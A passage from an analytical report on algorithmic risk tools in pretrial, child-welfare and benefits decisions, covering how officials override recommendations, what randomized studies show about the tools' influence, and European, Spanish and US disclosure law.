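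Because the booking charge matters so much, the officer who chooses it has a great deal of influence over the recommendation. Lum and colleagues report that this choice gets almost no oversight in San Francisco. California's list of violent offenses has more than 200 codes and includes misdemeanor assault. If police arrested our defendant after a shoving match, booking him for assault instead of a minor nonviolent offense would move him from the lowest level to the highest.

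An officer who knew the rules could use them to keep someone in jail. The study did not show that anyone had done so, but the researchers suggest tracking how often police choose the more serious of two similar charges and comparing the rates over time, between groups and between officers. A defense advocate could challenge weak charges early, although the police report usually doesn't exist yet when staff score the PSA.

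The argument for using booking charges is that they are available sooner. San Francisco needed the assessment within 24 hours, but prosecutors took about 48 hours to decide on charges. If staff had waited, everyone would have spent longer in jail, including the people the tool was supposed to help release quickly. Staff could not wait for convictions, because the pretrial period is over by then.

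Staff can undo some of the damage later. The 2022 manual tells them to update the PSA if a charge changes from violent to nonviolent or the reverse. The update helps only if a judge looks at the case again, and Lum and colleagues say that prosecutors often leave the booking charges unchanged.

The need for speed also doesn't explain why the charge should carry so much weight. Staff can calculate both main scores on the first day without it. All the stricter recommendations in the study came from rules about the current charge, and most of those rules were San Francisco's own additions to the formula. APPR now advises courts against automatic increases.

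Lovins and Magnuson report that staff in Multnomah County calculate the violence flag for research but leave it out of the report to judges, because other places had found that it labeled too many people as likely to be violent. The county bases its recommended level of monitoring on the two main scores, so an officer there cannot raise that level by choosing a more serious charge, although the judge still sees the charge.

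## When officials depart from the recommendation

Even when staff record every fact correctly and apply every local rule, an official in most courts and agencies can override the recommendation. A harsher override is stricter than the recommendation, as when a judge jails someone whom staff recommended releasing, and a milder override is more lenient. The adherence rate does not distinguish between them, as in the example of the invented Counties B and C.

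In *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues (2024) found that officials in a large southeastern US county followed the recommendation in 53% of cases. When they departed from it, their decisions were milder more than nine times in ten. The researchers contrast this with a 2022 study by Copp and colleagues of a southeastern district that used Virginia's pretrial tool. Judges there followed the recommendations slightly less often, in under half of cases, and tended to be harsher when they departed from them.

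### A county where judges rejected most advice to detain

The county had recently adopted the PSA. Bechtel and colleagues studied 8,486 people from 2017 and 2018 for whom they had both a staff recommendation and a judge's decision.

| | Judge detained | Judge released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff recommended detention | 2,984 | 3,635 | 6,619 |
| Staff recommended release | 352 | 1,515 | 1,867 |
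| Total | 3,336 | 5,150 | 8,486 |

Staff recommended detention for 78% of these people, but judges released 61%. Judges overrode 55% of the recommendations to detain and 19% of the recommendations to release.

The county's matrix contains no recommendation to detain, but pretrial staff could still enter one in the data system. They made 6,619 such recommendations, including for 1,112 of the 2,124 people with the lowest failure-to-appear score. Judges detained only 307 people with that score. The study's title refers to adherence to the PSA and its matrix, but its 53% figure measures how often judges agreed with the staff. An outsider who had read both the points table and the matrix would have expected no recommendations to detain.

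A court that publishes only totals may still reveal the direction of its overrides. Let h be the number of harsher overrides and m the number of milder ones. Then

h + m = decisions that did not match the recommendation,

h − m = people detained − people recommended for detention.

The second equation holds because each harsher override adds one person to the number detained and each milder override removes one. In this county, h + m = 3,987 and h − m = 3,336 − 6,619 = −3,283, so h = 352 and m = 3,635, as in the table.

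Bechtel and colleagues give the totals by race but not the direction of the overrides for each race. The equations supply the missing numbers.

| | People of color | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for detention | 5,751 | 860 |
| Of these, released | 3,082 (54%) | 549 (64%) |
| Recommended for release | 1,416 | 445 |
| Of these, detained | 302 (21%) | 50 (11%) |
| Adherence rate | 53% | 54% |

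The adherence rates are almost identical, but white people were more likely to receive a milder override and less likely to receive a harsher one. These differences offset each other, so someone who saw only the adherence rates would have had no reason to check whether judges treated similar defendants differently. The differences don't prove that judges did, because race did not significantly predict either kind of override once the researchers controlled for scores, charges and other facts.

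Among released people whose cases had ended, 17% of those released against staff advice had a new arrest, compared with 7% of those whom staff had recommended releasing. About half of all the cases in the study were still open, so these rates leave them out. The gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the scores and other differences.

Harsher overrides are more difficult to assess because the defendants stayed in jail. Of the 224 such cases that courts had closed, 73% ended without a conviction. That suggests many of the cases were weak, but not that the defendants would have returned to court.

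### The Dane County trial

A judge who agrees with a recommendation might have made the same decision without it. Finding out whether a tool influences judges therefore requires comparing similar cases in which they do and don't see it. A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, made this comparison possible, as described in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024). The DMF, or decision-making framework, was the set of local rules that turned PSA scores into a recommendation.

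From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county gave the PSA results to the court commissioner and the lawyers on both sides in a randomly chosen half of its first hearings, and to nobody in the other half. The commissioner chose between a signature bond, which lets a person go without paying, and cash bail, which requires a deposit. The researchers then followed up for two years.

The tool moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. The effect was clear among people with a new-arrest score of 5, the second highest.

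| Decision at a new-arrest score of 5 | With the PSA | Without the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

These changes did not reduce crime. Across all cases, 28% of people in the PSA group and 27% in the other group had new criminal activity, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail and racial fairness also did not change significantly.

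Griffin and colleagues offer two best guesses at an explanation. The PSA may not have distinguished well between people in Dane County, where those with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Cash bail may also have rarely changed what people did. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of people would get into trouble on a signature bond but not with cash bail, or would respond to a similar change in bail. If so, even a perfect prediction could not have helped the commissioner much, because the choice of bail made no difference for the other 95%.

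*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. It records the PSA's recommendation in every case, including those in which the commissioner, whom the paper calls the judge, never saw it.

| Share of all cases | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
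| Milder override: signature bond instead of cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher override: cash bail instead of signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All decisions to impose cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge had seen it and almost 70% of the time when the judge had not. The tool therefore accounted for less than 6 percentage points of the agreement, and the 75.5% alone could make the judge's reliance on it look greater than it was.

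Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested whether the tool made decisions more accurate. They counted two kinds of mistake: imposing cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble. Needless cash bail can't be observed directly, but random assignment lets researchers measure how much the tool changes it. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 people, and the same unknown number, N, in each half would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If 600 of those N people get one without the tool and 620 get one with it, then N − 600 people needlessly get cash bail without the tool and N − 620 with it, so the tool has prevented 20 of these mistakes, whatever N is.

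With this method, the researchers found no significant improvement in the accuracy of cash-bail decisions. They also estimated that if the court had always followed the PSA, it would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did, with no clear reduction in the other mistake. When the researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, its decisions were also harsher than the judge's.

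Whether the judge's decisions were better overall than the tool's recommendations depends on how bad one considers needless cash bail compared with failing to prevent a missed hearing or a violent crime. For missed hearings, the judge did better if needless cash bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as failing to prevent one. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35 times as bad. Below these ratios, the data don't show which did better.

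### Differences between places, months and judges

Other places have had different results, and the effect of a tool can change within weeks. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that introduced a risk assessment policy overnight. They compared cases from before and after the change and found that bonds requiring no money rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%. Neither effect lasted beyond two months, so the results of an evaluation would have depended on when it was done.

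The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released in Kentucky without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the state made risk assessments mandatory. But a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal group, found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration. It also found "tremendous variation across judges" in how closely they followed the tools.

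Recommendations can still matter in close cases. Albright used a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In close cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient bail decision 30% to 40% more likely. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an account of this research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, explains that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same, so judges were responding to more than the prediction. Albright's explanation is that a lenient recommendation protects a judge from some of the blame if a release goes wrong.

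Virginia uses a sentencing tool to identify drug and property offenders who could safely avoid prison. In 2016, judges gave an alternative sentence to only 42% of the people it rated low risk, and the rate varied widely among judges and courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize research on the tool by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that age, employment and marital status predicted milder departures, while Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than the tool's advice implied. The tool's influence weakened over time, which is evidence against the worry that judges gradually come to follow such tools without thinking.

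Overrides would be easy to defend if judges made them for good reasons. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, because a strict judge could otherwise appear more accurate just by releasing fewer people. To estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, they used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges with different release rates.

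On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Of the 62 judges studied, 90% did worse than the algorithm and only about six did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The more accurate judges overrode the tool about as often as the less accurate ones, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Their advantage seems to have come from information the tool lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, addiction and a defendant's finances, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also jailed more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Publishing each judge's override rate would therefore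 reveal very little about whose overrides were helping.

These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the tool. One reason may be that the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of the Dane County cases, while the judge working without it imposed cash bail in about 25%. A court that always followed the tool would therefore have been stricter overall, which helps explain the additional needless bail. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by holding the release rate constant. The studies also covered different tools and judges.

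The same judge can use a tool differently at different times. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual habits soon afterwards. The rate of missed hearings and new arrests hardly changed, so the additional detentions appear to have achieved little.

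### Child-welfare workers and wrong scores

Workers at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given most reports a score from 1 to 20 based on the chances that a child will be removed from home or reported again. For a time, a fault made the software wrongly read some facts about families as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

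If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the software labeled a report a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who did not want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of the reports with this label, but 57% of those that had it only because of an error. They rejected the label more often when it was wrong, even though the screen showed only a score and no explanation.

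Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported these choices, as social workers accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. When scores were too high, workers seemed to correct the error mainly at the top of the scale.

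De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for this success. The workers could still hear the allegations and look up the family's original records, which often contained the facts the software had misread. They had also learned the job before the tool was introduced. Workers trained with the score from their first day might not do as well. But *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a later study of the hotline, found no evidence that more experienced workers were better at compensating for wrong scores. It did find that senior workers were far more likely than less experienced ones to investigate reports with the same score.

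The hotline also differed from Kentucky's courts in how overrides affected racial gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite work by Albright, which found that the racial gap in incarceration grew after Kentucky introduced its tool. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. In Allegheny County, workers showed no comparable difference in their willingness to follow the mandatory label.

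Figures like these cannot show what officials were thinking. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses better evidence from recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county randomly gave some teams a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. These teams looked at the score only after discussing the report and forming a first opinion.

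The tool made no recommendation, so the teams had to decide what each score meant. The screen also showed the predicted rate of removal, which was below 5% for scores under 9 and reached 35% at a score of 20. Teams could have used those rates to choose a cut-off, but the researchers never heard a team do so. Caseworkers talked only about the score. They ignored scores near the middle of the scale, which one of them called "useless".

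When a high or low score agreed with a team's opinion, the caseworkers took it as confirmation, and nobody in the recordings questioned it. When it disagreed, they usually explained it away by saying that the tool gave too much weight to a family's past, or that it had no information about a recent divorce or the help a family was already getting. One team decided not to investigate a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them. Some of these criticisms were fair, since the score did not use anything from the current report.

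The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both cases the score was high (16 and 20), and the team switched from taking no action to looking into the report. Across the reports, scores were not significantly associated with decisions. The caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, and the county had only recently introduced the tool, so its influence could have grown later. At that stage, though, most agreement between scores and decisions would have been coincidental.

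### Making an override costly

In Allegheny County, a worker could investigate a report with a low score without approval but needed a supervisor's approval to drop one with the mandatory label. After the county introduced the tool, workers investigated 71% of the reports that qualified for the label under the corrected scores, up from 58% of similar reports before. Their overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, so the tool changed which families they investigated rather than how many. The data cannot show how much of this change came from the score and how much from the approval rule.

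An approval rule also makes the adherence rate harder to interpret. Suppose a worker thinks an investigation would be pointless but that persuading the supervisor would take an hour. The worker may let the investigation go ahead, and the record will show agreement. The remaining overrides will tend to be the ones workers feel most strongly about. An agency could raise its adherence rate this way without convincing any worker that the tool was right.

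Officials can be deterred from departing from a recommendation even without a formal rule. If Albright is right about blame, a judge who ignores a recommendation to detain takes a personal risk that following it would avoid. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor might reverse their decision "because of the score". Immigration officers, who almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, may have felt similar pressure from their superiors.

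In other systems, the person affected has to ask for an exception. Federal prisoners who score above PATTERN's cut-off, for example, have to petition the warden. Some privacy laws let people request human review after a fully automated decision, by which time it may already have harmed them. People who don't know about this right, or can't afford help with the request, are unlikely to benefit.

### Does human oversight protect people?

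Many governments permit algorithms in important decisions only if a person stays involved. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize officials' discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". The Supreme Court of Wisconsin reasoned similarly in *Loomis*, allowing judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as they used their own discretion.

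Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms have two flaws. First, most research finds that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they accept poor advice and reject good advice. Police in London, for example, believed the matches from a facial recognition system three times as often as they should have. Second, because such oversight fails, promising it makes a faulty tool seem safe and lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame for mistakes onto the officials who use it.

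Green proposes requirements for agencies rather than letting algorithms decide alone. An agency would have to explain in writing why a tool suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could use the tool only after public review and approval.

The case for discretion is strong, and Green acknowledges much of it. Public policies often have vague or conflicting aims, and no rule can anticipate every situation. Discretion also gives people some protection from the limits of the records, because a judge who is free to disregard the score can allow for a hearing missed because of a hospital stay or an inflated booking charge.

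The evidence does not fully support either side. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse decisions when they departed from the algorithm, as Green would expect. The hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected many errors, a case Green mentions as an exception. In both places, the officials who did well seem to have used relevant information that the score lacked. The right to override is therefore likely to be more useful when officials can see the original records and have time to read them. Officials who see only a number have little basis for deciding when it is wrong.

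Green's demand for evidence before adoption is reasonable, but a single review would not be enough. In Texas the policy's effect disappeared within two months, and judges in the mid-Atlantic city changed their behavior before elections. An agency that wanted to know whether its oversight worked would have to keep measuring it after approval.

### Whether small effects make scrutiny unnecessary

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If officials would have made nearly the same decisions anyway, scrutinizing a tool closely might seem a waste of effort.

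A small average effect can hide large changes for particular people. In Dane County's interim data, judges imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the PSA and 25.6% with it. In the full trial, however, the tool reduced signature bonds by 13 percentage points among people with a new-arrest score of 5. Griffin and colleagues say that the tool caused no harm, but some of these people had to find up to $500 they would not otherwise have needed, with no measurable benefit to public safety.

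Showing officials a risk score can also have most of its effect where the stakes are highest. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a risk score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, which is encouraging, but removing a child from home is among the most serious things a government can do to a family, even if it happens in few cases.

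*Better Together?* (2025) reports another field experiment, with 4,681 observations, in which randomly chosen child-welfare teams could consult a score for the risk of foster care. Decisions made with the score halved the gaps in harm between children of different races and between richer and poorer children. An evaluation that reported only the average for all children would not have shown this.

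A tool that has little influence now may have more later. ICE's release rate fell by about half when the agency changed its software, and this did not require officers to trust the tool more. An agency that stopped monitoring a tool because its effect was small could miss such a change.

The evidence for small effects is uncertain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dane County can be more confident in its own result because it withheld the tool from half of its hearings for more than two years and published the results. Without the trial, the county would have known the adherence rate, about 75%, but not that most of the agreement would have occurred without the tool.

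The objection is more persuasive as advice about priorities. If a careful trial finds that a tool changes almost nothing for any group, officials may learn more by studying how judges decide than by refining the tool's points. The county would also need a reason to keep paying staff to produce the scores.

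## What the law requires agencies to disclose

Few agencies run a trial like Dane County's and publish the results, so outsiders mostly depend on what the law requires agencies to disclose. Some laws allow inspection of a tool's formula or program. Others entitle a person to an explanation of one decision, and a few require figures on how a tool performs across many cases.

### Spain's ruling on the BOSCO program

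Spanish electricity suppliers use a government program called BOSCO to check whether a customer qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount for vulnerable households. The supplier enters the applicant's details, and the program reports that the person qualifies, that the person doesn't, or that it could not check. It gives a reason only in the last case.

Civio (2025), a Spanish watchdog foundation, describes its seven-year effort to obtain BOSCO's source code. The ministry responsible for BOSCO ignored Civio's request in 2018. In February 2019, Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical documents and test results but not the code. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the foundation showed in 2019 that errors in BOSCO were keeping eligible people from getting the discount. Civio found those errors without the code, which it wanted so it could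 look for others.

Two courts ruled for the government. They accepted that the state owned the copyright and that publishing the code would help attackers, who might reach connected tax and social security records or data on victims of domestic violence. The government also argued that BOSCO was only a tool within an ordinary administrative procedure, so an applicant could still challenge a refusal and a judge could check it against the law without reading the code.

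In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), Spain's Supreme Court reversed those decisions and ordered the government to give Civio the code. The court noted that Spanish law requires officials to give reasons for their decisions, including automated ones. In an automated system, those reasons lie in the parameters written into the code. BOSCO's refusals came without reasons, and applicants had no other way to find them out. This made refusals hard to challenge and mistakes hard to notice, while the program could repeat the same mistake for everyone in the same position. A description of BOSCO's intended behavior could not show whether its code matched the legal requirements.

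The judges accepted that disclosure carried some security risk, but the government's expert had said that this was true of any program. If such a general risk justified refusing disclosure, nobody could ever obtain a public body's code. The lower courts had failed to weigh the risk in this case against the public interest. Outside scrutiny could also expose weaknesses early enough to fix them. The copyright argument was weak because the state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty and was not competing in a market.

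The Tribunal Supremo held that transparency "may sometimes" require disclosing the source code, and it left courts to weigh the interests in each case. That is narrower than Civio's reading, which is that the ruling now applies to any program public administrations use to make decisions affecting citizens. The court also suggested that an agency could attach conditions to disclosure, such as a duty of confidentiality, so a watchdog might be able to read a program without being free to publish it.

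Civio won the case, but its *Management Report 2025* records that the government had still not handed over the code at the end of that year, and lists enforcing the ruling as a goal for 2026. Civio also counted 324 access-to-information rulings that Spain's central government had not obeyed between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 that regional and local bodies had not obeyed.

The code would reveal more about BOSCO than the points table does about the PSA, because no judge or caseworker makes a separate decision after BOSCO produces a result. It should contain the income limits and the rules for each kind of household. It would not show whether suppliers enter applicants' details correctly, whether the government records BOSCO uses are accurate, or how many eligible people the program has refused. Civio had told the judges that it was not asking for applicants' data. This helped its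 case, but it also means that the ruling gives Civio no way to count the mistakes.

### Idaho's law on pretrial tools

Idaho's law on pretrial risk tools covers more than the formula. EPIC's *Idaho enacts law requiring transparency in pre-trial risk assessments* (2019) describes it as the first state law specifically about the transparency of these tools. Its sponsor, Greg Chaney, told the public-records news site MuckRock that he worried about companies citing trade secrets to avoid disclosing their methods.

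FindLaw's *Pretrial risk assessment tools* sets out the three main provisions of Idaho's law. The public can inspect, audit and test all the documents and data that the builder used to create or validate a tool, along with written policies on its use. A defendant can review all the calculations and data behind his own score if the court considered that score. Neither the builder nor the user can invoke trade secrets to keep material on building, validating and using the tool out of a court case. Counsel Stack's *Idaho Code § 19-1910* gives the same wording for 2026.

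If staff counted one missed morning in court as two failures to appear, a defendant in Idaho could find both entries and question the second. The written policies should also include a county's decision matrix and list of excluded charges, if it has them.

The original proposal, *House Bill No. 118* (2019), would have banned any tool until the state or county had shown it to be "free of bias", and would have required a validation report on the agency's website. Lawmakers amended the bill in both chambers, and the final law contains neither requirement. The amendments also gave defendants the right to review their own scores and the public the right to see usage policies, so outsiders can learn more about how a court uses a tool than they could have under the original bill.

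The bias test would have been very difficult to pass. It required a tool to predict "successfully at the same rate" for protected and unprotected groups and to have balanced error rates. Suppose the first requirement means that the same share of high-risk ratings must turn out to be right in both groups. The invented example below has two groups of 1,000 people with different rates of rearrest.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
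|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 300 |
| High-risk ratings that were right | 300 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Share of all rearrests that the tool caught | 60% | 60% |
| Rated high risk among those not arrested again | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

The ratings are equally reliable for both groups and predict the same share of rearrests, but people who are not rearrested are more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk if they are in Group 1 than if they are in Group 2. When the groups' rearrest rates differ, no imperfect tool that predicts at least some rearrests can make all three percentages equal. A strict reading of the bill could therefore have banned every pretrial tool in the state.

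In November 2024, Idaho's highest court ordered that, from January 1, 2025, the state's courts could consider only the PSA and Virginia's pretrial tool (*In Re*, 2024). To keep using a tool, courts must validate it locally within five years, and again every five years. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the results, but the public can inspect the validation records under the 2019 law. Bannock County had already adopted the PSA in 2023 and planned to document its first 18 months of use for a local validation.

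The law's plain wording also covers the data behind the PSA's points. Arnold Ventures has not released those data to the public, yet the order approves the PSA without mentioning them. The law doesn't specify who must supply a builder's records when the builder is in another state, or what happens to a tool if nobody does. It also opens records without requiring anyone to create them, so a county that never counts its judges' overrides would have nothing on them to disclose.

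### When a score counts as the decision

European privacy law gives disclosure rights to the person affected by a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from important decisions that rest solely on automated processing. Where such a decision is allowed, they can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

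An organization could try to avoid these duties by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and weights secret. It argued that only the lender made decisions.

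The court's reasoning ran as follows.

1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if the decision rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly serious effects on someone.
2. The word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that a person will repay a loan.
3. SCHUFA calculated that probability automatically.
4. The result had serious effects, because banks refused a loan in almost every case where the probability was too low.
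5. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would lose their protection. The bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen, and SCHUFA could explain it but would have no duty to do so.

Under the ruling, which the law firm Michalsons reproduces, a SCHUFA score is itself an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The court sent the case back to Germany to settle whether a national exception allowed the scoring.

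The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. How often a lender's decisions match the score would be a poor measure of reliance, because the lender might have independent reasons to refuse most people with low scores. Dane County's judges, similarly, often matched recommendations they had not seen. To prove that a lender draws strongly on a score, an applicant may need evidence of how decisions change when the score changes, and the lender holds that evidence.

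The ruling also has little direct effect on criminal courts and police, because a separate EU directive governs most of their use of personal data. Its reasoning is more relevant to a welfare office that buys scores from a contractor.

### Why a formula does not explain a decision

Once Article 22 applies, the person still needs to know what counts as meaningful information. That question arose in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached it.

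The court reasoned that the right exists so that people can give their side and contest the decision, which they can't do if they don't understand the information they receive. The GDPR also requires organizations to communicate in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step in the calculation meets this requirement. The company must instead explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can tell which of her personal data it used and how. The court suggested that the company could, for example, explain how far a change in the data would have changed the result.

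For the defendant in the earlier sections, such an explanation could be that his new-arrest score would have been 2 instead of 3 if he had been 23. That is easier to use than a table with nine factors, and he can check it against the published point values. But it explains only the score. He would also need to know whether the difference changes the recommendation in his case, as it does in New Orleans but not in San Francisco.

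Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025*, a lawyer's summary of the case, notes that a court can examine the disputed material in private. A company that claims secrecy must give the material to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

This ruling does not conflict with the one on BOSCO seven months later, because the two concerned different needs. A customer contesting one refusal needs an account she can follow, and the court held here that a formula explains too little. In BOSCO, the court held that a description was not enough, since a watchdog testing whether a program obeys the law needs the instructions themselves. The Tribunal Supremo made a similar distinction, observing that the GDPR's duty to explain does not require handing over source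 code but does not rule it out. A public body could therefore owe a refused applicant a short explanation and a watchdog the complete program.

### California's validation reports

California's SB 36, passed in 2019, focuses on a tool's results across many cases. County agencies that use a pretrial tool must validate it at least once every three years. The law defines validation as measuring how accurately and reliably the tool predicts missed hearings and new offenses, and any biased or unequal effect by gender, race or ethnicity. Agencies must publish these validation studies along with the tool's factors, weights and scoring rules. The state's Judicial Council, which sets policy for the courts, must list the agencies that comply and must report on outcomes and possible bias in pretrial release.

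The county studies follow that definition. They mainly compare scores with what released people later did, both overall and separately for men and women and for racial groups. They give the local failure rates that a county needs to set its cut-offs. They are much less useful for finding out how a county treats people with a given score, because a tool can predict well even where judges ignore it.

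California requires agencies to publish validation studies, but outsiders can't repeat a study without the individual records. Those records contain sensitive information about people who may never have been convicted. Idaho's law opens the validation data to auditing and testing.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places duties on deployers, the organizations that use an AI system, as well as on the companies that build one. Its high-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and some police assessments of whether a person will offend. For these uses, a deployer must monitor how the system works, generally keep its logs for at least six months, and assign trained people to oversee it.

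Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The assessment covers the process in which they will use the system, for how long and how often, who could be affected and how, and what human oversight there will be. Officials write it before they have any results, so it can describe the oversight they plan but not show whether that oversight works.

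Public bodies must register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, where the public can read only a summary of the assessment's findings. Entries for police, migration and border control go into a restricted section that only certain authorities can open. A European version of ICE's detention tool could be registered without the detainees it assesses being able to read the entry.

Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right isn't limited to solely automated decisions, so it still applies when an official is involved. An honest explanation would then have to cover what the official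 did with the score.

Simple tools may not be subject to any of these duties. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. BOSCO, which checks applicants against legal criteria, probably falls outside it, even though it decides who gets a benefit. The PSA is harder to classify, because people add up its points by a fixed rule but the developers derived the points from data.

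These rights also depend on when the Act's duties take effect. The Act originally set most high-risk duties to begin on August 2, 2026, but gave public authorities until August 2030 for many systems already in use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for uses such as benefits and policing until as late as December 2027. Anyone relying on these rights will need to check the dates in the amended text.

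### Registers in Britain and the Netherlands

A public register can tell people that a tool exists, which they need to know before they can ask about it. The United Kingdom made its standard template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, mandatory for central government departments in 2024. The requirement is government policy, not statute, so a citizen cannot sue for a missing record in the way Civio sued for BOSCO's code. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by that January, though more have appeared since.

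The template is better than a bare list because it includes questions about who is responsible for a tool, which data it uses, how it fits into the decision process and how people review its output. A department can answer the last question by writing that a trained official makes every final decision. That answer may be true, but readers would not learn how often officials disagree with the tool or whether they have time to do so.

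The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022 and has encouraged public bodies to use it, but they have no general legal duty to do so. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked central government organizations which AI systems they were using or testing and found 433, only 5% of which were in the register. Some of the others were experiments or minor office tools that the public may not need to know about. But with so many systems missing, people couldn't conclude from the lack of an entry that an agency had no AI system.

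Both registers also describe a tool as it was when officials last edited the entry. If an agency removed a recommendation overnight, as ICE did, the general description in its entry could still be accurate, because the tool's purpose, its data and the supervisor's final say would not have changed. Readers would need a dated list of changes to notice the removal.

### US federal rules on high-impact AI

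In April 2025, the White House budget office set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21. Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the system or obtain a waiver.

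Most of this happens inside the agency. The public gets an annual inventory of AI uses and summaries of any waivers, but does not routinely get the impact assessments or monitoring results. The rules may therefore improve how an agency uses a tool without giving outsiders a way to confirm the improvement.

The phrase "principal basis" raises the same difficulty as strong reliance did in the SCHUFA case. ICE could say that a supervisor makes every final detention decision, and Hausman needed the agency's individual records to show how much the tool's recommendation mattered.

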